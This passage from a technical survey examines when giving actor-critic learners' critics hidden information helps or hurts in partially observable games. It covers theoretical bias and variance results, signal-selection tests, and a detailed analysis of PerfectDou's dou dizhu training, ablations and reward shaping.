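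Cacciamani and colleagues prove that this way of collecting games leads to an optimal coordinated strategy if the teammates have the same information apart from their own moves. The proof does not cover dou dizhu, where each peasant holds a private hand. The peasants take turns and see each other's plays, so they can coordinate to some extent without a secret signal, but the landlord sees the same plays. Even a perfectly accurate critic would not let the peasants randomise together in a way hidden from the landlord, because PerfectDou's policies receive no shared random signal.

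## When should a full-information critic help, and when should it hurt?

Showing a critic the hidden cards can make its predictions more accurate and still make the policy worse. The critic may lack something the policy knows, which pushes training in the wrong direction on average, or the direction may be right on average but too noisy to learn from well. Researchers have proved results about both problems and about how fast each kind of critic learns, mostly for settings simpler than a card game.

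### A critic that sees the card but not the player's view

In the peek game, paying 0.05 to see the card and then using it well is worth 0.59, while going bold without looking is worth 0.20. Suppose the critic's input always includes the card but not whether the player has peeked. Peeking does not change the card, so the critic makes the same prediction before and after a peek.

Now take a policy that peeks in 5% of games, chooses correctly when it does, and otherwise goes bold. If the card is High, a player who has just peeked will play safe and score 0.1, while a player at the start of the game will score −0.95 on average. The critic cannot distinguish these two situations and meets the second one twenty times as often, so it predicts −0.90 for both. For a Low card it predicts almost exactly 1. If training uses these predictions to judge the peek, its value comes out as

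0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × (−0.90) − 0.05 = 0.19

This is slightly less than 0.20, so training makes the policy peek even less. The critic would favour peeking only if the policy already did it in more than about 6% of games. A critic that also receives the player's view can learn that a player who has peeked at a High card will score 0.1, and it values peeking correctly, at 0.59.

The error arises because training scores the peek using the critic's prediction one move later. If training used only final results to score moves, the gradient would be correct on average, even with the same critic as a baseline.

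Baisero and Amato prove that a critic that sees only the true state is generally biased. They consider two histories that leave the player with the same beliefs about the hidden state but lead it to act differently, so the expected results differ. The critic's predictions, averaged over those beliefs, are the same for both histories, so it must be wrong about at least one.

They also show that such a critic often has no well-defined value to learn, because the mix of pasts that lead to a given state changes over the course of a game and the critic receives neither the past nor the time as input. Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over all visits to a state, giving later visits less weight. They find that the bias remains and can be arbitrarily large.

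Adding the player's history solves both problems. The history determines how the player will act, and the state determines how the rest of the game will respond. With both inputs, the exact values average to the own-information value, as in the derivation for PerfectDou. A state-only critic is also safe when the player's current observation already reveals the state and the policy uses nothing else. The robot tasks of Pinto and colleagues were close to this case, which may be why their critic worked.

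Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, training each method 20 times on each task. In Heaven-Hell, a corridor forks towards a good exit and a bad one, and the player has to visit a priest elsewhere to find out which is which. The other tasks also require the player to find something out and remember it.

| Tasks | Own-information critic | State-only critic | Critic with both |
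|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell, two sizes | fails | fails | solves both |
| Shopping, two sizes | learns | slow, ends with a worse policy | learns faster or better than either |
| Car-Flag | fails | learns | learns |
| Cleaner | learns | learns, then collapses | learns |
| Memory-Four-Rooms, two sizes | learns | fails | learns |

At the fork in the larger Heaven-Hell task, the state-only critic predicted the same value whether or not the player had visited the priest, so it could not give the visit any credit. The critic with both inputs predicted a higher value after the visit.

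PerfectDou's critic receives both kinds of input, including the same fifteen past moves as its policy, so this objection does not apply to it.

### The right direction with more noise

Even with the bias removed, the hidden cards may not help. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) prove that a critic given every player's observations and moves produces the same expected gradient for each player's policy as a critic given only that player's own information. The theorem applies to teams with a common reward. It assumes the same policy network in both cases, memories of finite length, and critics that have converged to the exact values, which they call unrealistic.

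Under the same assumptions, the proof in the later paper by Lyu and colleagues also gives the size of the extra variance that a better-informed critic brings. In the notation used for PerfectDou, and leaving out a constant factor, it is

E[ Var( Q(D(h), a) | I, a ) · ‖∇log π(a | I)‖² ]

The extra variance from a full-information critic depends on how much the value of a move varies between deals that look the same to the player, and on the squared length of the gradient of the move's log-probability. It is zero only if the hidden information never changes the value of a move for which that gradient is nonzero.

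Their Guess Game is an extreme case. Two players each see a random bit and then pick a bit. The team scores 10 if both players pick the bit their partner saw, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. Neither player can do better than guess, so an own-information critic correctly values every pick at 0. The full-information critic predicts 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its predictions have a variance of 50. They are more accurate, but the policy can learn nothing from them.

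The variance formula applies to exact action values. It doesn't cover PerfectDou's method, which subtracts a baseline from sampled results. With that method, hidden information halved the variance in the bold/safe game. The extra variance should shrink as a game goes on. Baisero and Amato note that it is small when a player has nearly worked out the state, and in dou dizhu every card played narrows down what the other players could hold.

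Because the expected gradients are equal, giving the critic extra information does not help a team escape a poor joint strategy either. In the Climb Game, two players each choose A, B or C at the same time. They score 11 if both choose A, but −30 if one chooses A and the other B. If both choose at random, A scores −6.3 on average for either player, while C scores 3.7 for the first player and 1.7 for the second. A critic that sees both choices learns that A with A is worth 11, but each policy's update still averages over the partner's possible choices. Over 50 runs of each method, both kinds of critic led the players to C with C, which scores 5. A single controller choosing for both players always learned to play A with A.

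In several of the 2021 experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the extra noise seems to have hurt performance. In Dec-Tiger, two players face two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. They can listen for clues, and they score best if both then open the treasure door at the same moment. Players trained with the better-informed critic stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates, which kept changing each player's behaviour and made it too risky for the partner to rely on. In Capture Target, two players have to catch a moving target at the same time. The better-informed critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. A larger grid gives each player more possible observations, so more of what the partner sees is hidden.

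These are the exceptions, since the two critics performed about equally on most of the tasks. Both papers describe a trade-off in which an own-information critic gives steadier updates, while a better-informed one is easier to train. The later paper recommends a critic with both history and state for many tasks because it usually does well in practice, despite its higher variance.

### Aliasing and the speed of learning

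Hidden information has a clearer advantage once we stop assuming exact values. Lambrechts and colleagues compare how far each critic can be from the true values after limited training. Their main finding concerns aliasing, which they illustrate with a small game.

The player stands outside one of two rooms and can enter it or move to the other door. Once inside a room, the player cannot leave. The left room has a treasure that gives a reward of 1 on every step after entry, and the right room has a tiger and gives no reward. The doors are labeled, but both rooms are dark inside. The player remembers only its latest observation: left, right or dark.

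Suppose the policy always enters, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Entering the left room is worth 9 and entering the right room is worth 0. An own-information critic receives only the observation "dark" inside either room. If half of its dark training positions are in the treasure room, its estimate for "dark" is 5. If it learns the value of each door from its own prediction one step later, its estimate for both doors is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

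This error can reverse the policy's preferences. For a player outside the tiger's room, swapping doors is actually worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and entering is worth 0. The aliased critic values swapping at 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 and entering at 4.5, so it ranks entering higher. A critic that is given the player's room values the treasure room at 10 and the tiger's room at 0, so its estimates for both doors are correct.

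The general result consists of two upper limits on the critic's average error:

- Full-information critic: error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift
- Own-information critic: error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias

The term ε_td comes from training on a limited number of samples. It shrinks with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many. ε_app comes from the limits of the function that represents the values. ε_shift comes from a mismatch between the positions the critic trains on and the later ones whose values it relies on. The last term is

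ε_alias = 2/(1 − γ) · ‖ E[ Σₖ γᵏᵐ · TV(b̂ₖₘ, bₖₘ) ] ‖

where γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the example) and m is the number of steps the training target looks ahead. The belief b gives the probability of each hidden state according to everything the player has observed, and b̂ gives the probabilities according to what it remembers. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities the two beliefs assign to any event. The outer bars denote an average over the player's memories and moves.

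More training reduces ε_td but not ε_alias. If the player's memory keeps everything relevant, ε_alias is zero and the full-information critic loses this benefit. PerfectDou's policy has a list of only the last fifteen moves, so if the landlord passed on a pair of sevens before that, the list no longer includes that evidence about the eights. PerfectDou also relies mostly on actual results when it computes advantages, which should limit the damage from this kind of error.

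The formula does not give the size of the advantage. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100. If the two beliefs differ by 0.01 at every step and the target looks one step ahead, ε_alias is 200, twice the maximum value. The other terms may also differ between the two critics. Values that also depend on the hidden cards may be harder for a simple function to represent, which would raise the full-information critic's ε_app. The proof therefore identifies an error that only the own-information critic has, but does not show that this critic's total error is larger.

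Lambrechts and colleagues extend the comparison to the trained policy. Aliasing again adds error only with the own-information critic, but another error term may be larger with the full-information critic. Their algorithm finds each policy update by choosing a vector w so that w · ∇log π(a | I) fits the advantages as closely as possible. This expression does not depend on the hidden cards, so it cannot match advantages that vary with them.

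The bold/safe game shows the size of the mismatch. For a 50/50 policy, ∇log π is +0.5 for bold and −0.5 for safe. The own-information advantages are +0.05 and −0.05, which w = 0.1 fits exactly. With full information, the advantage of bold is +0.45 against a Low card and −0.55 against a High one, with the signs reversed for safe. The best w is still 0.1, but the fit's typical error rises from zero to 0.49. Since w is the same, the policy in this game ends up the same. The mismatch only makes w noisier to estimate, even though the bound counts it as a lasting loss.

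The analysis makes several assumptions that programs like PerfectDou do not satisfy. It assumes a linear critic (a weighted sum of fixed features), a similarly simple policy, and a fixed rule for what the policy remembers. It also assumes that there is one learner in an unchanging environment, and that every policy during training keeps visiting the situations the best policy would visit. Neural networks learn what to remember, so their aliasing may fall during training, but Lambrechts and colleagues argue that it can still matter throughout, particularly at the start.

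### When is learning provably efficient?

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* shows that the samples and computation needed to train a student to copy a full-information teacher grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, if the environment meets the "deterministic filter condition". Roughly, this means the student can always work out the true state from its observations. It can then infer everything the teacher knows, so there is no imitation gap.

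Actor-critic training requires a weaker condition. The environment must be "observable", meaning that two different beliefs about the state predict noticeably different observations. Under this condition, a new algorithm that weights the critic's values by an estimated belief needs polynomially many samples and quasi-polynomial computation, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

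Dou dizhu seems to fail both conditions. A peasant's own hand and the cards on the table look the same whether the landlord or the other peasant holds the last two eights. The peasant can infer who holds them only from how the others play.

According to *To Distill or Decide?*, this work offers some evidence that privileged information allows a better trade-off between samples and computation than the best-known algorithm without it. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that the result concerns a new algorithm, which learns a model of the environment and was designed for games of limited length with finitely many states. The result does not apply to the usual method of giving a critic extra inputs, and the work includes no direct comparison with an own-information critic.

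### Choosing what to show the critic

Any signal that depends on the true state leaves the gradient unbiased, so developers can choose whichever signals make learning easiest. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests for choosing them, the first of which needs no trained critic or policy.

1. A random policy plays a few hundred episodes, and the program records the candidate signal and the eventual return at each step.
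2. One model predicts the return from the player's history and move, and another predicts the signal from the same inputs. The program subtracts both predictions, which leaves the parts that the player's own view does not explain.
3. The program measures how strongly the two leftovers depend on each other. It then shuffles the return leftovers between episodes 1,000 times and measures again. If the shuffled data rarely show such a strong dependence, the signal probably contains something new about the result.

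The second test is to train one critic with the signal and one without, then check whether the signal reduces the squared error on episodes that neither was trained on. This measure is more direct, but it requires training a critic for every candidate signal.

Ebi and colleagues tried both tests on a synthetic problem with 20 states, each described by five numbers. The player sees the first two, and the reward depends almost entirely on the fourth and fifth. A low p-value is evidence that the signal is informative. The last column shows the return over all of training.

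| Numbers the critic sees in addition | p-value, first test | p-value, second test | Area under learning curve (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.80 | 107 |
| Third | 0.17 | 0.40 | 108 |
| Fourth | 0.12 | 0.04 | 108 |
| Fifth | 0.19 | 0.23 | 110 |
| Third and fourth | 0.07 | 0.01 | 107 |
| Third and fifth | 0.11 | 0.12 | 111 |
| Fourth and fifth | 0.04 | 0.003 | 123 |
| All three (full state) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 119 |

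An ordinary critic, which sees only the player's own information, scored 106. Both tests give their lowest p-value for the fourth and fifth numbers together, which also produced the best training results. The second test also gives a very low p-value for the third and fourth numbers, but these brought no visible improvement, so a signal can improve the critic's predictions without helping the policy.

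Each area is an average over ten runs, with a standard error of about 5,000 or 6,000. The best signal's lead over the own-information critic is therefore suggestive, but its lead over the full state could easily be chance.

Ebi and colleagues also trained policies on twelve benchmark tasks, six of them from Baisero and Amato, with 20 runs per method. In Shopping, where the player must find an item on a grid, giving the critic only the distance to the item led to faster learning than giving it the full state. In Heaven-Hell, the full state did slightly better. Smaller signals can also save training time. In the two Memory-Four-Rooms tasks, training with the full state was 58% and 66% slower than with an own-information critic, while training with a small view of the player's surroundings was 6% and 12% slower.

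The other six tasks come from POPGym, a collection of tasks in which the player sees only part of the situation. Five are card-based memory tests. The table gives the average return at the end of training.

| Task | Own information | Full state | Best partial signal | Worst partial signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess whether the next card is higher | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Name the suit from four cards ago | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
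| Keep naming the first card's suit | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Count how often a card has appeared | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Find matching pairs of face-down cards | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Balance a pole without seeing speeds | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

Hidden information helped most clearly in the pole task. Giving the critic the pole's rotation speed helped as much as giving it the full state, while the cart's speed helped only a little. In the counting task, a critic with the full state did worse than one with no hidden information, by more than the variation between runs would easily explain.

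Ebi and colleagues conclude that well-chosen signals can match or beat the full state. The table supports "match" for most tasks, but the best partial signal is selected from three to five candidates, which biases the comparison in its favor. The matching-pairs task is an exception, where they write that the full-state critic appeared to struggle, but it had the highest average in their results, with very large differences between runs.

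The lowest score in the third row came from a critic that received the first card's suit, which the player has to remember. One possible reason is that the actor and critic share a memory network in these tasks. An own-information critic needs the first card to make good predictions, so training it helps the shared memory retain that card. Training a critic that receives the card directly doesn't have this effect. If this is right, separate networks for the actor and critic would avoid the problem.

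Both tests would be easy to run on a card game, but the first could be misleading if the players moved at random. Knowing that an opponent holds two eights matters much more when everyone plays well enough to exploit it. Using games played by a partly trained policy would probably make the test more reliable.

### What self-play changes

The gradient theorems and the bounds of Lambrechts and colleagues treat the other players as part of a fixed environment. In self-play, the other players stay fixed only within a single update. Every policy then changes, which leaves the critic's values partly out of date. If training computes new values from these old ones, the errors can build up.

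Lyu and colleagues expect a better-informed critic to adapt more easily because its training targets vary less. Their argument concerns teams, but card games give a further reason to expect this. An own-information value depends both on how the others will play from now on and on what their earlier moves reveal. In the dou dizhu endgame, leading the fives wins five times in six if the six possible deals are equally likely. If the landlord stops passing on a pair of sevens when it holds the eights, its pass rules out the one deal in which the fives lose. Leading the fives is then worth 1, although the rest of the game is unchanged. An own-information critic has to learn this new value, whereas a full-information critic already values the lead correctly in each of the six deals and only sees them in different proportions.

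Self-play still tends to cycle with either critic. In the bounds of Lambrechts and colleagues, the best policy is the best one for a fixed environment. In self-play, that is the best reply to the current opponents. A more accurate critic may only help the program find that reply sooner, before the opponents change again.

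## What did PerfectDou gain from the hidden cards?

Yang and colleagues trained PerfectDou both with and without the hidden cards, which gives a direct estimate of what PTIE contributes in a full-size card game. The estimate needs careful interpretation because PerfectDou uses the hidden cards in both the critic's input and the reward.

### The rules of dou dizhu

Dou dizhu, or "fight the landlord", uses a pack of 54 cards that includes two jokers. Suits don't matter. From highest to lowest, the cards rank red joker, black joker, 2, ace, king and so on down to 3. Each player receives 17 cards and then bids to become the landlord, who takes the last three cards, leads first and plays for double stakes. *AlphaDou* (Lei and Lei, 2024) describes a version in which players bid one, two or three points and the highest bidder becomes the landlord.

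Players can put down single cards, pairs, three of a kind, runs of at least five consecutive cards, and several longer combinations. Some of these can carry a "kicker", an unrelated card or pair that the player wants to get rid of. Four of a kind is a bomb, which beats everything except a higher bomb or the rocket, which is the two jokers together. A game is worth 2 points to the landlord and 1 to each peasant, and every bomb or rocket doubles the stakes. In a game with one bomb and the rocket, the landlord wins or loses 8 points and each peasant 4.

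The peasants have to cooperate, but they can signal only through the cards they play. A peasant with a hopeless hand can still win by helping its partner. *DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) shows a position in which a peasant is about to lead and its partner has one card left. The program leads a 3 rather than a 4, because the partner's last card might be a 4, which beats a 3 but not another 4.

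Researchers usually report two scores. Winning percentage (WP) is the fraction of games won, and average difference in points (ADP) is the average points gained per game. The two can rank programs differently because bombs change the points at stake but not who wins. Zha and colleagues found that a program trained for WP plays bombs aggressively, even in games it is going to lose, while one trained for ADP is much more cautious. The cards dealt strongly affect the result, so most experiments skip the bidding and play every deal twice, with the programs swapping sides.

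### The program to beat

DouZero, the main opponent in the PerfectDou experiments, learns only from the information available to each player. During self-play, it chooses the move it values most, except for a random move 1% of the time. After each game, it adjusts its predictions towards the actual result. It has a separate network for each of the three seats. Zha and colleagues trained it for 30 days on one server with four graphics cards, and it beat every earlier program they tested.

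DouZero's developers also tried an actor-critic version, which failed in the single run they report. They attributed this to the number of possible moves. Dou dizhu has 27,472 possible combinations, and one hand can offer hundreds of legal ones. DouZero's network receives each move as the cards it contains, so what it learns about one combination carries over to similar ones. An ordinary actor has a separate output for every move and cannot generalise in this way.

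### How PerfectDou is built

Yang and colleagues had to make an actor work in this game before a full-information critic could be of any use. They cut the number of moves to 621, mainly by merging combinations that differ only in their kickers. Merging reduced four kinds of move with several kickers from 26,945 combinations to 94. Once the policy has picked one of these 94, a fixed rule chooses the kickers. The rule gives priority to cards that appear in few of the player's other legal moves, and then to low cards. The policy can therefore never learn an unusual choice of kicker for these moves, but it has far fewer options to explore.

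The policy receives the player's own hand, the recent moves, the cards each player has played, the landlord's three extra cards and the number of cards each player has left. It also receives a description of each available move, such as whether it is a bomb and how many more plays the player would then need to empty its hand. The critic also receives the other two hands, but it and the policy share the part of the network that processes the player's own view. Training the critic may therefore affect how the policy processes earlier play, in addition to affecting the policy through the advantages.

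Yang and colleagues trained the models for the three roles for 2.5 billion steps, using 880 processor cores and eight graphics cards. The resulting program was the strongest in 2022, but programs by Fan and Farina, by Sokota and colleagues, and by others have since beaten it.

### A reward based on everybody's cards

PerfectDou's bonus comes after each play and measures progress by the smallest number of plays that would empty a hand if nobody interfered. Yang and colleagues calculate this number with an algorithm for a problem from a 2015 Chinese programming olympiad. They then define the gap

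G = landlord's minimum − smaller of the two peasants' minimums

A positive gap means a peasant is closer to finishing than the landlord. When the gap changes from G₁ to G₂, the landlord receives a bonus of k(G₁ − G₂), where k sets the scale, and each peasant receives half that amount with the opposite sign.

In the paper's example, the landlord needs five more plays to finish and the peasants need three and seven. The gap counts only the peasant closer to finishing, so it is 5 − 3 = 2. The landlord then makes a play that neither peasant can beat and needs only four more. The gap falls to 1, so the landlord receives k and each peasant loses k/2. If the other peasant goes from seven plays to six, the gap stays the same and neither peasant earns anything.

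The bonus gives feedback long before the game ends, but it is crude. In the earlier endgame, the peasant about to lead holds two fives and a queen and needs two plays. In five of the six deals, the partner also needs two. Leading the pair or the queen reduces the leader's count to one and earns each peasant k/2, whereas leading a lone five earns nothing. The bonus thus quickly discourages breaking up the pair. But the pair and the queen earn the same bonus because the count doesn't reflect whether anybody can beat the cards, even though leading the pair wins five times in six and leading the queen only three.

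PerfectDou does not discount later rewards, so the landlord's bonuses over a game of T plays add up to

k[(G₀ − G₁) + (G₁ − G₂) + … + (G_{T−1} − G_T)] = k(G₀ − G_T)

All the gaps in between cancel. The starting gap G₀ depends only on the deal, so the policy cannot affect it. The final gap G_T depends on how the game went. If the landlord wins, it needs no more plays, so G_T is minus the number of plays the nearest peasant still needed. A landlord who wins when that peasant is three plays from finishing therefore collects 2k more than one who wins when the peasant is one play away. The official score is the same in both cases if the number of bombs is the same.

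Training can then favour the wrong plan. Suppose the landlord can choose between two plans, neither of which involves a bomb.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 60% | 50% |
| Plays the nearest peasant still needs if the landlord wins | 1 | 3 |
| Plays the landlord still needs if it loses | 1 | 1 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average final gap | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Plan A is better by 0.4 points, but Plan B earns 0.8k more in bonuses, where k is the bonus scale, so training will favour Plan B if k is above 0.5 points. Yang and colleagues list a scale of 50, so the bonus would have far outweighed the score if the score entered training in ordinary points.

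Rewards of this form normally have a guarantee against such distortions. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the best policy stays the same when the reward is increased by the change in some function of the position, called a potential. In PerfectDou, the landlord's potential is −kG. But Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that, in tasks that end, the guarantee holds only if the final potential is zero. In his counterexample, two possible endings are worth 0 and 100 and have potentials of 1,000 and 10, so a learner with little or no discounting prefers the ending worth 0. He also gives a two-player game in which a non-zero final potential creates an equilibrium that the original game does not have.

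Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the condition intuitively. Each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the last one, so the potential it added stays in the total. PerfectDou could have satisfied the condition by setting the gap to zero when a player ran out of cards. The landlord's total bonus would then have been kG₀ regardless of how the game went.

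Yang and colleagues instead removed the bonus for the final stage of training and fine-tuned the program on points alone. They found the bonus extremely useful for speeding up learning, but fine-tuning without it gave a better ADP. We would expect this improvement if the bonus had been pulling the policy away from the real objective.

### Matches against programs and people

Over 10,000 deals, each played twice, PerfectDou scored a WP of 0.543 and an ADP of 0.143 against DouZero, which had trained for about 10 billion steps, four times as many as PerfectDou. Luck decides many games of dou dizhu, so a WP of 0.543 is a bigger advantage than it may look. Yang and colleagues report that in online games between people, the better player usually wins 52% to 55% of the time when playing for points.

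Later measurements confirm the result and show that PerfectDou's lead over this version of DouZero did not come from lucky deals. Sokota and colleagues obtained an ADP of 0.142 from 100,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.004, and Fan and Farina report 0.141.

It is weaker evidence of strength against other opponents. PerfectDou won 54.3% of its games against RHCP-v2, a program with hand-written rules, and 58.4% against DeltaDou, a learned program that searches during play. RHCP-v2 therefore did better against PerfectDou than DeltaDou did, even though DeltaDou won 69.1% of its games against RHCP-v2.

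PerfectDou's lead over DouZero comes mostly from its play as the peasants. In another test over 100,000 deals, Yang and colleagues also paired a PerfectDou peasant with a DouZero peasant. The table shows the landlord's average score.

| Peasants | DouZero as landlord | PerfectDou as landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Two from DouZero | −0.465 | −0.375 |
| One from each program | −0.534 | −0.448 |
| Two from PerfectDou | −0.676 | −0.606 |

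Replacing DouZero's landlord with PerfectDou's gains 0.090 points against DouZero's peasants. Replacing both of DouZero's peasants with PerfectDou's gains 0.211 points against DouZero's landlord, more than twice as much. A pair with one peasant from each system does worse than the average of the two matched pairs, so part of each matched pair's strength seems to come from training together.

Yang and colleagues believe that training with hidden cards improves cooperation between the peasants. This is plausible because a critic given the partner's hand can detect when a sacrifice helped. But they do not show how the peasants play when the critic lacks the hidden cards, so the gain could also come from something else in the program. Their individual examples have the same problem. In one, a peasant's partner plays a pair of tens. DouZero passes, but PerfectDou plays a pair of queens, which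 matches the landlord's lowest pair, so the landlord cannot easily get rid of it. Yang and colleagues credit the hidden-card training for this move, but they do not show what a version trained only on the player's own information would have done.

PerfectDou also played 1,260 games with skilled human players, winning 62.5% of them and gaining 0.590 points per game on average. Each game had one human and two copies of the program, with the human playing either as the landlord against both copies or as a peasant partnered with one copy against the other. Yang and colleagues do not say how many games were of each kind, which makes the result hard to interpret. When PerfectDou plays itself without bidding, the peasants win 61.3% of games and gain 0.608 points on average. So if the humans were nearly always the landlord, players as good as PerfectDou could have produced about the same result,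 but if they split their games evenly between the roles, PerfectDou was clearly stronger.

### Taking the hidden cards away

PerfectDou and DouZero differ in many ways, so matches between them can't isolate the effect of the hidden cards. To measure that effect, Yang and colleagues trained four versions of PerfectDou for a billion steps each, then played each version against the fully trained DouZero over 100,000 deals.

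| Critic sees hidden cards | Bonus from hidden cards | WP | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.524 | 0.014 |
| No | Yes | 0.486 | −0.057 |
| Yes | No | 0.540 | −0.201 |
| No | No | 0.346 | −0.709 |

Without either use of the hidden cards, the program scored 0.723 points per game less than the full system. Restoring the critic's hidden cards alone recovered 0.508 of these points (70%), and restoring the bonus alone recovered 0.652 (90%). The two together added much less than the sum of their separate gains, because the full-information critic added only 0.071 points once the bonus was in place.

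Against a DouZero trained for the same billion steps, giving the critic the hidden cards added 0.797 points without the bonus and 0.090 with it. The smaller gain with the bonus makes sense, because the bonus and the critic both indicate whether a play brought the learner's side closer to winning than the other side. The bonus does this directly after each play, while the critic has to learn it from results.

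Only the last row of the table shows training without hidden information. The reward in the second row still depends on all three hands. Comparing the third row with the last shows that a full-information critic by itself adds 0.508 points and 19 percentage points in games won.

When the critic could already see the hidden cards, the bonus raised ADP by 0.215 but lowered WP by 1.6 percentage points. The version without the bonus won more than half its games but lost points overall. If its average win was worth 2 points, its average loss must have been about 2.8 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that without the bonus, the program risks losing points to win a game. This is a little strange, because that version trained on points alone and the bonus does not account for bombs. The most likely explanation is that a billion steps were too few to learn from such erratic scores, and the bonus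 provided a steadier substitute.

### How far to trust the comparison

The sampling error in these matches is small. If the standard error is close to the 0.004 that Sokota and colleagues found for the same number of deals, even the 0.071 difference is more than ten times the standard error of a difference between two matches. But playing more deals can't show how much the results would change if Yang and colleagues trained the programs again, and they report no repeated runs for any version. An unlucky training run alone could easily produce a gap of 0.07 points but is unlikely to produce one of 0.5 or 0.7.

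The four versions share the same algorithm, merged moves and own-view features, so these cannot directly explain the differences between the versions. They do matter for the comparison with DouZero. Yang and colleagues tested the features by giving DouZero the ones they had designed for PerfectDou. After a billion steps each, PerfectDou beat this version by 1.350 points per game and the ordinary DouZero by 1.270. The features did not help DouZero, though they may still be important to PPO. There is no similar test for the merged moves, which could be the main reason an actor worked here after failing for Zha and colleagues.

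Besides hidden information, the bonus uses a count of the fewest plays needed to empty a hand, which is knowledge about dou dizhu that DouZero had to discover for itself. Players can calculate this number for their own hand without seeing anyone else's. A bonus for reducing only the player's own number might have produced part of the 0.652-point gain. Yang and colleagues did not test one, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from seeing the other hands.

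Removing the bonus may also have changed how strongly training favored randomness. Training rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, with a weight of 0.1. If nothing rescaled the rewards, removing a bonus with a scale of 50 made randomness much more important relative to everything else. The two versions without the bonus might then have done better with a smaller weight on randomness. Rudolph and colleagues found that PPO needs careful tuning in games of this kind, and Yang and colleagues don't report tuning each version separately.

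The comparison also stops early. At a billion steps, the full system was almost level with DouZero on points. By 2.5 billion, it led by 0.130 in a match of 100,000 deals. Yang and colleagues did not train the other three versions for that long, so it is unclear whether the hidden cards made PerfectDou a better player in the end or only a faster learner. They released the finished model but not the training code, citing a business conflict, so other researchers cannot simply continue the experiment.

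## How does it compare with training on each player's own information alone?

Fan and Farina made a cleaner comparison than the PerfectDou ablation, using three smaller games. They repeated training with different random seeds and calculated exact exploitability, so the results depend much less on a lucky run or the choice of opponent.

### Independent PPO against MAPPO

Independent PPO gives each player's critic only that player's view, while MAPPO gives the critic the full position. Fan and Farina matched the learning rates and trained each method for 2,000 rounds of 2,048 self-play games.

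Two of the games are nine-cell versions of tic-tac-toe and hex in which players can't see the opponent's marks. A player who tries to mark an occupied cell loses the turn. In the third game, liar's dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players then take turns raising a claim about how many of the four dice show a given face, until one challenges the other's last claim.

A win scores +1 and a loss −1 in all three games. An agent's exploitability would be 0.12 if a best-responding opponent won 56 of every 100 games against it and lost 44.

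The table shows exploitability for different values of λ, the blend setting in generalised advantage estimation. λ runs from 0, which relies on the critic's prediction one move later, to 1, which relies on actual results. "Own" and "full" refer to the information the critic receives.

| λ | Hex, own | Hex, full | Tic-tac-toe, own | Tic-tac-toe, full | Liar's dice, own | Liar's dice, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
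| 0 | 0.180 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| 0.9 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.108 | 0.116 |
| 0.95 | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.121 |

The standard errors range from 0.002 to 0.014. At the usual value of 0.95, the full-information critic did slightly better in two games and slightly worse in liar's dice, but each difference was less than twice its standard error.

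The gap is much wider at λ = 0, where the full-information critic gave its best result in every game and the own-information critic gave its worst. At this setting, any error in the critic passes directly into the policy's update. An own-information critic has to infer which hidden positions are likely to predict the result, and it apparently did this too poorly for the policy's update to depend on it alone.

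Liar's dice may be different because it hides less information. The two board games average about 1,100 positions per information set, while liar's dice has only 25, one for each roll the opponent might have, so an own-information critic has little to infer. This explanation also fits the large effect of the hidden cards on PerfectDou's critic, since information sets in dou dizhu are much larger, although the games differ in many other ways.

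Tuning can make up for the missing information in these small games. Fan and Farina also varied the weight of the reward for randomness in training. With half the default weight, the own-information critic reached an average exploitability of 0.106 across the three games, close to the full-information critic's best average of 0.105, which used λ = 0 and the default weight. Fan and Farina do not report a run with λ = 0 and half the default weight, so the full-information critic might still do better with that combination.

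The much larger study by Rudolph and colleagues shows how well own-information training can work. They used the version of PPO in OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games. It is based on single-agent code in which the actor and the critic normally receive the same input, so their critics almost certainly saw only each player's own information. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each of five games, then retrained the best five combinations ten times each. In direct matches, their best PPO policies beat those from neural fictitious self-play by 0.09 to 0.28 points per game.

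ESCHER, one of the algorithms that did badly in all five games, uses hidden information in training, because it learns the values of complete game histories. But its training also differs from PPO's in other ways. In particular, it collects games with uniformly random moves, which makes the positions that matter hard to reach. Its failure therefore shows only that using hidden information can't make up for a method's other problems.

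### The noise from future moves

Even a perfect full-information critic leaves noise from the players' random choices of move, as in the earlier matching-pennies example. Fan and Farina trace this noise to generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the critic's surprises after each move:

Â = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the full position at step t, V is the critic's prediction and rₜ is any reward at that step. The first surprise, δ₀, measures the move being judged. The later ones average zero if the critic is accurate, but they add noise in any single game.

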